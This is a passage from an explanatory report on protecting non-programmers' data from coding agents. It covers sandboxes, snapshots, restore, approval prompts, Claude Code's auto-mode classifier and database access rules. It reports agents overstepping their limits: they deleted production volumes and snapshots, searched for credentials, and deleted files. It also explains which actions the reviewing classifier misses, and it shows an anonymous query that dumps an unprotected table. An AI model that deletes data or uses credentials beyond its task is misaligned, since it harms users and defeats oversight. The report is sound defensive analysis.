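Many programmers object that tight limits stop ordinary work, and that people respond by turning the protection off. Anthropic's own list of known problems supports this objection. In the sandbox, most database programs can't connect even to an address the user has allowed. Some common tools for online services fail on a Mac, as do logins that open a browser window. The shop owner would run into several of these problems in a week.

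Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. The suggested remedy is to exempt the Docker commands one needs, for example with the pattern `docker compose *`. Exempt commands run with the user's full access. That pattern also covers `docker compose down -v`, the command that emptied the shop's calendar, so an owner who followed the instructions to get her app running would have exempted that command too. Anthropic recommends narrower patterns, but to write one she would need to know which Docker commands are dangerous.

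Claude Code also lets the agent propose rerunning a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside. In the ordinary mode, the user sees a prompt headed "Bash command (unsandboxed)", but in the mode that skips permission checks, the retry runs without a prompt. A setting turns these retries off.

The objection is strongest where the only alternative to a failed command is unlimited access. Often a little more access would be enough. If a program needs one more folder, Anthropic recommends adding that folder to the sandbox's list and keeping everything else closed. The user has to edit a settings file to do this, which is reasonable for programmers. A tool for beginners could ask the user a plain question and then make the same change itself.

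A sandbox may also reduce interruptions for the user. Because the operating system limits the damage sandboxed commands can do, Claude Code can run most of them without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this for file access. It tested a system on 112 routine tasks and found that the system, YoloFS, needed fewer interactions with the user while agents succeeded as often as before. The result doesn't extend to databases and online accounts, where restrictions seem to cause more trouble.

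### Smaller grants and slower deletions

Some vendors now give permission for one step at a time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. When the sandbox is also on, the agent attaches to each command a list of the network addresses it needs, and the reviewing model checks the command and the list together. If it approves, only that command can reach those addresses, and access ends when the command does. The user doesn't have to know what a package registry is, but she does depend on the reviewing model's judgment.

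Railway wants agents to stop using tokens left on disk. Its newer connection for agents has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects to open, then issues short-lived credentials, so a forgotten one soon stops working. The connection gives the agent a fixed set of tools, but if those include deletion, the agent can still misuse it during the session on any project the user has opened. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The old tokens also still work for anyone who has them.

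Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it, an option called masking. A command receives a meaningless placeholder, and when it contacts an approved address, a separate program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value. This keeps malicious code from copying the credential but not from using it at approved addresses, so masking would not have protected PocketOS if Railway's address had been on the approved list. The user has to set up masking for each credential, and on a Mac, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them.

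Another approach is to remove the dangerous operation. Version 8 of Prisma, a set of database tools for programmers, no longer includes the command that resets a database (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). An agent therefore can't run that command, but with a powerful enough credential it can often get the same result by sending instructions straight to the database.

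After the PocketOS incident, Railway chose to delay deletions. A request to delete a volume through its API still succeeds at once, but Railway now keeps the data for 48 hours, during which the user can undo the deletion. It also delays the deletion of backups. This answers much of the objection about broken tasks, because companies' automated scripts for deleting old volumes would stall if Railway started requiring confirmation, but a delay doesn't affect them. Customers still want narrower tokens as well. When sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what the company would change, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that scoped keys "would be nice though".

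The delay doesn't cover data that an agent overwrites, and it helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane knew within minutes, but if an agent deleted the bicycle shop's bookings on a Friday evening, the 48 hours would be over before the owner opened on Monday.

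## What can a snapshot restore, and what can it not?

Unlike Railway's delay, a snapshot taken before the mistake can restore overwritten data as well as deleted data. Nobody knows in advance which step will go wrong, so the tool has to take snapshots constantly. Copying everything each time would be slow and expensive, so storage engineers use a technique called copy-on-write.

### Copy-on-write

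A storage system divides data into blocks and keeps a list of the blocks that make up the current version. Say the bicycle shop's bookings fill four blocks, A to D. To take a snapshot, the system copies the list and leaves the blocks where they are.

When the agent then changes a phone number in block C, the system writes the new contents to an unused block, C2, instead of overwriting C. It replaces C with C2 in the live list, but the snapshot's list still includes C. If the agent next deletes everything in D, the system drops D from the live list but keeps the block, because D is still in the snapshot's list.

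| Moment | Live list | Snapshot's list | Blocks on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snapshot | A B C D | none | 4 |
| After the snapshot | A B C D | A B C D | 4 |
| After the change to C | A B C2 D | A B C D | 5 |
| After the deletion of D | A B C2 | A B C D | 5 |

The system restores the bookings by making the live list match the snapshot's list again. It doesn't move any data, so restoring a large database takes hardly any longer than restoring a small one.

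The space a snapshot needs depends on how much has changed since the last one. Turso, a database company that makes a file system for agents called AgentFS, says a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs about 1 MB of extra space. But AgentFS copies whole files rather than blocks, so a small edit to a long video would take up as much extra space as the video itself.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, measured how much time it adds to take a snapshot after every tool call (each command or request an agent sends). They recorded an agent's work on system administration tasks and replayed it with and without snapshots. Their copy-on-write system, Planarian, which also saves the memory of running programs, added 1 percent to the total time, while full snapshots added 20 percent. On a set of software build tasks, Planarian added less than 3 percent and full snapshots added 59 percent.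 Planarian is faster partly because it takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next response.

A snapshot of this kind shares most of its blocks with the live data, so a failed disk can destroy both. It doesn't replace a backup on another machine.

### Database branches and point-in-time restore

The same trick can produce a second working copy of a database, called a branch. The branch starts with its own list of the same blocks, and anything written to it goes into new blocks that the original never uses. An agent can therefore wreck a branch without affecting the original.

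Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, also records every change and keeps that history for a set retention period. It can reconstruct the database as it was at any moment in that period, which is called point-in-time restore. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) explains that a restore just points the live database at the earlier state.

Replit combined these features in May 2025. When a user previews a version of her app from three days ago, Neon creates a branch of the database as it stood at that time, and Replit loads the code saved at the same point and connects it to the branch (Soto, 2025, *Replit App History*). The user can click around the old app and make a test booking without changing her current data. If she decides to restore the old version permanently, the branch replaces the current database.

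Two months later, this feature was probably what saved Lemkin's data.

### Replit's recovery rules

A checkpoint is a snapshot that the tool takes as the agent works. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent creates one after finishing a feature, after testing a change and before trying to fix a serious error. Each checkpoint contains the app's files, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the development database, and is labelled with the time and a short AI-written description. A user who goes back too far can go forward again, but once she makes new changes, the later checkpoints belong to a separate line of history.

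In mid-2026, Replit's *Data recovery* still told users to select "Database" if they wanted a rollback to include their data. According to Replit's current instructions, a rollback restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory together. Restoring everything together is a safer default for someone who doesn't know her app has a database. Checkpoint rollback is available on every plan, but it never changes the production database.

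The production database has its own point-in-time restore, which Replit turns on when it creates the database. By default, the user can restore the database to any second of the past seven days. Pro, Teams and Enterprise customers can extend this period to 28 days if they pay for the extra storage. Any user can shorten it to as little as six hours or turn the history off.

Replit has since added scheduled backups for paying customers, who have to switch them on. The backups are complete copies, taken daily around midnight, and don't depend on the point-in-time history. Core customers can keep them for seven days and those on higher plans for up to 28. Neon archives a database after 24 hours without use, and the backups then stop until the next scheduled time after somebody connects. A shop that closes for a fortnight might therefore find a gap in its list of backups, but this doesn't mean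 that data is missing.

### A mistake noticed on day nine

Suppose the shop owner renames her phone column and gives the wrong answer to Replit's question about it when she publishes the change at 14:10 on Monday 2 November 2026. The live database then has a `mobile` column with 400 blanks. She notices on Wednesday 11 November, when she needs to ring a customer.

Under the default setting, her history on that Wednesday goes back only to 4 November. The last state that contained the numbers, from 14:09 on 2 November, expired two days before she looked for it. Choosing a longer period now won't bring it back. Scheduled backups don't help either, because the Core plan also keeps them for seven days. If she had been on Pro and had already chosen 28 days, she could have restored the numbers until 30 November.

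Even with the longer history, a restore to 14:09 replaces the whole database. If customers have made six bookings a day, 54 bookings disappear along with the mistake, and people will arrive with bicycles the shop isn't expecting. If she had noticed at closing time on the Monday, she would still have lost that afternoon's bookings. Replit warns that after a restore she can go back to an even earlier moment but not a later one, so she has to copy the new bookings elsewhere before restoring.

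She could also leave the live database alone. Replit lets her browse the database as it stood at an earlier time without changing anything, so she could look up the numbers she needs and type them into the live calendar. This is tedious for 400 customers, but she loses no data. A database administrator would probably make a branch from 14:09 and copy just the one column back.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested the same problem on small text files. An agent edited a file, somebody else edited it afterwards, and a program then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later edit in all eight tests. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the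 same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

The experiments used artificial files and included few tests, so the results don't measure how often this happens. They do show that checking whether the old data came back is a poor test of a restore. In another of the experiments, undoing the creation of a database table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed a row that had been added in the meantime.

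### When code and data come from different moments

Restoring the database to 14:09 will probably also break the shop owner's booking form for every customer until she restores the old code. The old database has a column called `phone`, but the published app looks for one called `mobile`.

Rolling back only the code causes the opposite failure, because the old form tries to save numbers in a `phone` column that the live database no longer has. Replit tells users to restore the database, roll the app back to the matching checkpoint, and publish again. To find that checkpoint, the owner has to compare the time of her restore with a list of AI-written descriptions. She also loses whatever else the agent has built since that checkpoint.

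If a tool restores the files but not the agent's record of the conversation, the agent may continue as though its earlier changes were still there. If the tool erases that record too, the agent may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both the files and the conversation, then adds a short summary of the failed attempt.

They tested this on 82 engineering assignments with two OpenAI models. With both models, agents that could rewind completed more assignments than agents that carried on from the damaged state, started over with notes, or had a safety model review each action. The safety reviewer made the stronger model do markedly worse. Being able to rewind seems to help agents finish their work, which gives vendors a commercial reason to build the feature.

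### Emails, payments and copied data

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restore. Something must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person restoring it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A snapshot cannot recall a confirmation email once it has reached the customer, or make leaked phone numbers private again once a stranger has copied them. It also doesn't cover data held by outside services, so if the agent deletes a mailing list at the email company, only that company can restore it.

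Payments are a little different because a refund can return the money. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls such actions "compensable", meaning that they can't be exactly reversed but a further action can lead to an acceptable result. The refund may still arrive after the customer's rent is due.

A restore can even cause a new problem outside the database. Suppose the app marks each booking after sending its confirmation email. If the owner restores the database to a moment before a booking was marked, the app may send the email again. An app that records payments this way could charge a card twice. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects so that an agent doesn't repeat them after a restore.

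Planarian also tries to reverse changes on other people's servers. It places a program between the agent and an outside database. When the agent requests a change to some rows, the program saves their old values, then makes the change and records which rows it affected, all as one operation that either succeeds or fails completely. To roll back, the program reverses the changes from newest to oldest. It rejects any request it cannot reverse. On 50 database tasks, this and the local snapshots together added 3 percent to the time the tasks took.

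The prototype handles only databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's data. That assumption suits a development database but not a live calendar where customers keep booking.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back, and that even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments. AgentRewind, for example, restores only the files in its workspace.

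### Snapshots that the agent can delete

In February 2026 Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to move a website. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) adds that the database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and that the automated snapshots were deleted too. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a support plan that adds 10 percent to his bill.

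As happened at PocketOS, the customer's own snapshots were no use, and the hosting company had to rescue the data. If an agent's credential lets it delete snapshots, the same mistake that deletes the data can delete them too.

An agent that can write to a project on a laptop can also delete the project's version history, because Git, the version control program most programmers use, normally keeps that history in an ordinary folder inside the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, an experimental file system in which the agent can take snapshots and return to them, but only the user can make the changes permanent or discard the whole session. The operating system rejects requests to do either when they come from the agent's programs.

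### What local agents' checkpoints leave out

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user, and typing `/rewind` lists them. It keeps the 100 most recent file snapshots in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only the changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands, which are text commands that an agent sends to the operating system.

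Commands caused both of the Windows deletions described earlier. A rewind would not have restored the profile folder that the agent removed in August with `rm -rf`. In the September case, a rewind would have removed the faulty script if the agent had written it with the editing tool, but it would not have restored the 48,218 missing files.

Claude Code's checkpoints also omit edits the user makes by hand outside Claude Code and most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Companies that build products with Anthropic's development kit have to turn file checkpoints on, according to the kit's instructions.

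Cursor says its similar feature stores checkpoints on the user's computer, records only the agent's changes and clears old checkpoints automatically. In the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a user who couldn't find the restore button learned that it doesn't appear for agents that run in the cloud. In another thread, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user of a pre-release version reported that a rollback undid the main agent's work but not the subagents' changes. A partial rollback could leave a beginner worse off than no rollback, because the app would then mix two versions.

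Some tools save the state of the project instead of logging edits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the agent OpenDev, whose original undo log also missed the effects of shell commands. A second system in OpenDev uses Git to save the project at every step that changes files. This captures more, but it leaves out anything outside the project and any files the project's Git settings exclude, which are often large or sensitive. Of the file-damage reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42 percent involved harm outside the project.

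YoloFS avoids these gaps because every program the agent runs has to go through it to reach a file. It holds all changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted.

The researchers tested YoloFS with 11 routine commands that did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in ten cases. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight, but in the other three it mistook the damage for the command's normal result. In one of those three, a script copied an app's source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The deletion was still waiting for the user's approval, so she could have refused it.

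The test projects were tiny, and YoloFS runs only on Linux, which few beginners use. Still, its list of changes would suit the shop owner better than a command would, because she can't interpret `rm -rf` but would understand that the agent was about to delete 15 years of photos.

### Finding a restore without the agent

In the same study, among the reports where the outcome was clear, 40 percent of users had permanently lost some or all of the affected data. Another 31 percent could recover easily, though this helps only users who know that recovery is possible. People are more likely to post about disasters than about near misses, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

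Many people will ask the agent to undo its own work. Participants in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of programming with AI assistants, had tried this and said it worked poorly for large changes. An agent asked to reverse a change may write new code that resembles the old version, whereas a restore brings back the version the tool saved. Lemkin's experience shows that the agent can also be wrong about whether a restore is possible. The vendor should therefore provide a visible restore button, with a label the user understands, that works without going through the chat.

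Replit does this fairly well for development, where a "Rollback here" button sits beside each checkpoint. The production restore is harder to find. The shop owner would have to open the Database tool, select Production, open Settings and expand "Point-in-time recovery" under "Advanced", while her calendar was empty and customers were in the shop.

Once there, she can inspect the old data before restoring it, which is the most useful protection against choosing the wrong moment. However, the view shows tables and rows, so she has to work out what the restore would remove. Replit could let her decide without knowing what a column is by comparing the two states and showing that the restore would bring back 400 phone numbers and delete 54 bookings.

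## Do confirmation prompts protect people who cannot read them?

A permission prompt is supposed to prevent the damage that a snapshot repairs afterwards. But the bicycle shop's owner can't understand a prompt showing `docker compose down -v`, so she has to go by experience. If the last twenty commands did no harm, she will probably approve this one too.

Studies from 2026 suggest that even programmers, who could read the line in a confirmation prompt and refuse it, often don't, which makes prompts a poor main protection for anybody.

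### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier count, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97, so the 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How people avoid the prompts is more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, nearly half of the active users who run Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program,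 which can delete a folder as easily as `rm -rf` can.

People can get so many prompts that they stop reading them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. It is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs by habit when these look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they install an app, and few understood them.

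Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review an agent's actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70 percent versus 43 percent). Heavy users probably hear of more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The results are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but they give little reason to think that a warning about careless approval would change what the shop owner does.

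Reading the prompt may not be enough either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. According to the survey, this is typically enough for technical users to assess the action, but not for other people. Sometimes it isn't enough for either group. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. In the 290 incident reports counted in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 incidents and uninformative prompts to 31.

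### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was described as a coding study. The testers worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it.

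Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its action classifier, a separate model that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

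One might expect the two together to be safer than either alone. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

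If either one could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which is a small improvement for making people answer every prompt.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

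A human reviewer could still be useful in some cases. The testers were answering a steady stream of prompts, and someone who saw only two a week might read them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different policies for when to ask, using assumed rates of fatigue, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

The experiment has weaknesses. Anthropic paid for it and published it to justify a change to its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked for more independent confirmation of another result in the same announcement, about attacks hidden in web pages. The testers were also working outside their own projects, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

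Independent experiments support this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sometimes went beyond what the user had asked. People explicitly approved most of those actions when the agent asked, according to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The experiment also had users set standing rules before the day began, one for each kind of consequence. These rules blocked less of the unwanted behaviour than prompts or an automated reviewer did, so a sign-up questionnaire would probably not solve the shop owner's problem.

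Most of this evidence comes from people who work with software. The testers who approved the dangerous command could presumably have recognised it, but most weren't paying attention. The shop owner could read every prompt carefully and still not recognise a dangerous command. She might refuse more often out of nervousness, but she would then refuse safe commands too, and her booking page would never get finished.

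### How auto mode decides

In Anthropic's "auto mode", the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic released the mode in March 2026 as a research preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen another mode. In newer versions, sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Claude Code's sandbox is still off unless the user turns it on, so many people now use auto mode without the isolation that Anthropic first recommended.

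In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans. This change matters more for people who cannot program, because many of them use Cowork rather than Claude Code. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists Auto as the default for individual and Team customers, and Manual, which asks for approval, for Enterprise customers.

The agent in Claude Code can normally read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which Anthropic has tuned to block too much rather than too little. If that decision is to block, the classifier reviews the action again with longer reasoning.

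The second step keeps auto mode usable by reducing false alarms. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick first step alone wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two steps together stopped 0.4 percent. If the process interrupted people much more often, they would go back to switching off all the checks.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic generally also removes command results and file contents, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

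If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to showing permission prompts.

No request can override the built-in rule against sending code, credentials or other private data to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. She can override the other rules by asking for the exact action. These include rules against changing a production database, mass deletion in cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. A general request isn't enough. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a direct instruction to overwrite it does.

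Some of these rules fit the accidents described earlier. Anthropic's list of things to block includes an agent that runs into a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. The classifier also treats a limit that the user states in the chat as a reason to block, so a code freeze like Lemkin's would no longer depend only on the agent following it. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, because it is not stored as a separate rule.

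### What still gets through

In the experiment with the testers, the classifier allowed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or about one in nine. An earlier version missed 17 percent of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It has many chances to make that mistake when people describe what they want in general terms.

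In the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the spring version of auto mode vague tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The system let through most of the unauthorised actions. They deliberately chose borderline cases and say that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, but the shop owner's "clear out the test bookings" is a similar request. The classifier doesn't normally receive the rows the agent has read, so it may have no way to identify which bookings are tests.

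Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits, reasoning that users can review them through version control, but someone who has never heard of version control won't know to do this. If the booking app keeps its data in a text file in that folder, the agent can empty the file without any check. Claude Code's checkpoints cover such edits, so the owner could undo the damage if she knew about the rewind command.

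A more basic weakness is that the classifier judges a command mainly by its text. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked the agent to update a database by running `make migrate`. The project's instructions for that command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for that exact command.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection and records what changes. A model then compares those changes with the request. In the database case, the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command and restored the copy. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part.

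On 102 tasks with hidden damage of this kind, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut the share that ended in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. Both systems ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so 62.7 percent isn't the failure rate of the product people use. Giving the reviewing model a record of the effects also reduced false alarms, cutting the share of harmless tasks it blocked from 61.8 to 1 percent, even though those tasks looked the same as the dangerous ones. Caper can't test a command that acts on somebody else's server, such as PocketOS's deletion request to Railway, because the request can't leave the sealed copy.

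There is less evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but people had to choose auto mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

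On these results, auto mode is a better default than prompts for someone who can't read commands, but it isn't sufficient. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and tells Cowork users to "stay close" when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. For the shop, changes to its only booking database are high-stakes, and the owner can follow that advice only if the tool shows her something she understands.

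### Asking about consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the wording of a prompt matters by having 80 volunteers review an agent's requests in office tasks such as email and purchasing. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the full invoices and asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives no sign of the problem.

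Each volunteer used one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
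| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The plain statement did better than the log, but the difference could be chance, since the estimate ranges from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

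People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, even with the ordinary prompt. But half of the requests were unsafe, and nobody had time to get tired. At 33 seconds each, a hundred such prompts would take 55 minutes, so a tool could reasonably use them only for the few actions that need a decision.

For the frozen booking page, such a statement might be "This will permanently delete all 400 bookings. There is no backup." The owner can answer that without knowing what Docker is. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed.

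The statement has to be accurate, so the tool shouldn't base it on the agent's own account. An agent that has mistaken live data for test data will describe the deletion as a clean-up. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor to record which files each step had used. It detected 89 percent of the violations in their tests, and the reviewer would have had no useful statement about the other 11 percent. Caper's trial run could supply the facts for local commands.

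Cowork requires explicit permission before it permanently deletes any files, even in auto mode. This is the right place for a prompt, but the details in the prompt matter. Nick Davidov had given permission to delete "temporary files" before his family's photos disappeared. He would have had a better chance of stopping the deletion if the prompt had listed a folder called "Photos" and some 15,000 files.

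### Plans, typed phrases and delays

With plan approval, the user makes the decision at the start. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the project until the user accepts. The user has only one plan to read, and it is mostly in ordinary language. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people do read plans, but it doesn't measure safety, since a user may reject a plan because she dislikes the design.

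A plan also can't cover what the agent decides later. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume to get around an unexpected obstacle, so a plan written beforehand is unlikely to have mentioned the deletion. Once the user accepts a plan, the first option Claude Code offers is to carry it out in auto mode, where the classifier has to catch any departures from the plan. In another study that Salerno and colleagues summarise, 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, but this preference doesn't establish that they catch more mistakes that way.

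Before an irreversible step, a tool can ask the user to type a phrase such as "delete 400 bookings". This is harder to do by reflex than pressing a button, and the phrase contains the consequence. Auto mode already works somewhat like this, because a user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. But if the agent supplies the wording, the user may just copy it. The phrase also has to go into a box that the agent cannot fill in. None of the experiments described here measured whether typing a phrase leads to better decisions.

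They didn't test waiting periods either, so the evidence for these delays comes from incidents. Railway's 48-hour delay helps because the user only has to notice the damage in time, rather than foresee it. A plain message would make the user more likely to notice: "The agent deleted 400 bookings on Friday at 18:05. You can restore them until Sunday at 18:05."

A delay can also give the owner time to stop some actions that a snapshot can't undo. If the agent writes an email to all 400 customers, the tool could hold it for an hour before sending. The owner can read the email and cancel it, even though she can't check the code that sends it.

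## Who should lock the finished app, the user or the platform?

When a stranger reads the bicycle shop's customer list, no prompt appears, because the agent finished its work weeks ago. Only the app's access rules can stop the stranger, but the agent probably wrote those too, and the owner has never seen them.

### From the browser straight to the database

In a conventional web app, a program on a server stands between the visitor and the database. It holds the database password and sends each visitor only what the page needs. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, makes that program optional. It generates an interface called the Data API that lets the visitor's browser query the database directly, so an agent has a good deal less code to write. Supabase says that many Lovable projects use its databases and that Lovable sets them up automatically.

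Each query carries a public key, which every visitor's browser downloads along with the page. The key identifies the project to Supabase and marks the sender as an anonymous visitor. Once a visitor logs in, her browser also sends proof of which account is hers.

Suppose the shop owner has added accounts so that customers can follow their repairs, and the database has this table, called `customers`:

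| user_id | name | phone |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Ana | 555-0117 |
| 23 | Ben | 555-0123 |
| 31 | Chloe | 555-0131 |

When Ben opens his page, the code in his browser sends a query for his own row:

`/rest/v1/customers?select=name,phone&user_id=eq.23`

Anyone can copy the public key out of the page and send a shorter query:

`/rest/v1/customers?select=*`

This request is for every column of every row. The filter that limited Ben's page to Ben's data was in the page's code, which runs on the visitor's computer, so a visitor can leave it out. No server program checks for the filter, so the only remaining protection is row-level security, the database's own rules for each row.

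A correct rule for this table is one line long:

`create policy "own row" on customers for select to authenticated using (auth.uid() = user_id);`

It applies to reading (`select`) by people who have logged in (`authenticated`), and the database returns a row only if the account number of the person asking matches the one in the row. The shorter query returns very different results depending on whether the agent wrote that line:

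| State of the table | A stranger receives | Ben, logged in, receives |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | all three rows | all three rows |
| On, with no rules | nothing | nothing |
| On, "anyone may read" | all three rows | all three rows |
| On, "anyone logged in may read" | nothing | all three rows |
| On, "own row" | nothing | Ben's row |

Ben's page looks the same to him in every state except the second. The fourth state is easy to miss even in a careful test, because a logged-out stranger gets nothing. But if the app lets anyone sign up, the stranger can get access just by making an account.

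If security is on but no access rules are set, the database returns an empty list and the app looks broken. An agent that tests whether pages work will therefore notice when access to a table is too restricted, but may never notice when anyone can access it. The agent can also easily fill the empty page by letting everyone read the table.

Visitors to the booking page need to see which hours are free, even if they have no account. Row-level security works on whole rows, so a rule that lets them read the bookings would also show them the names and phone numbers. A careful programmer might keep the occupied hours in a separate table that contains nothing else, but the shop owner would have no reason to ask for one.

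### Lovable's answer to its first leak

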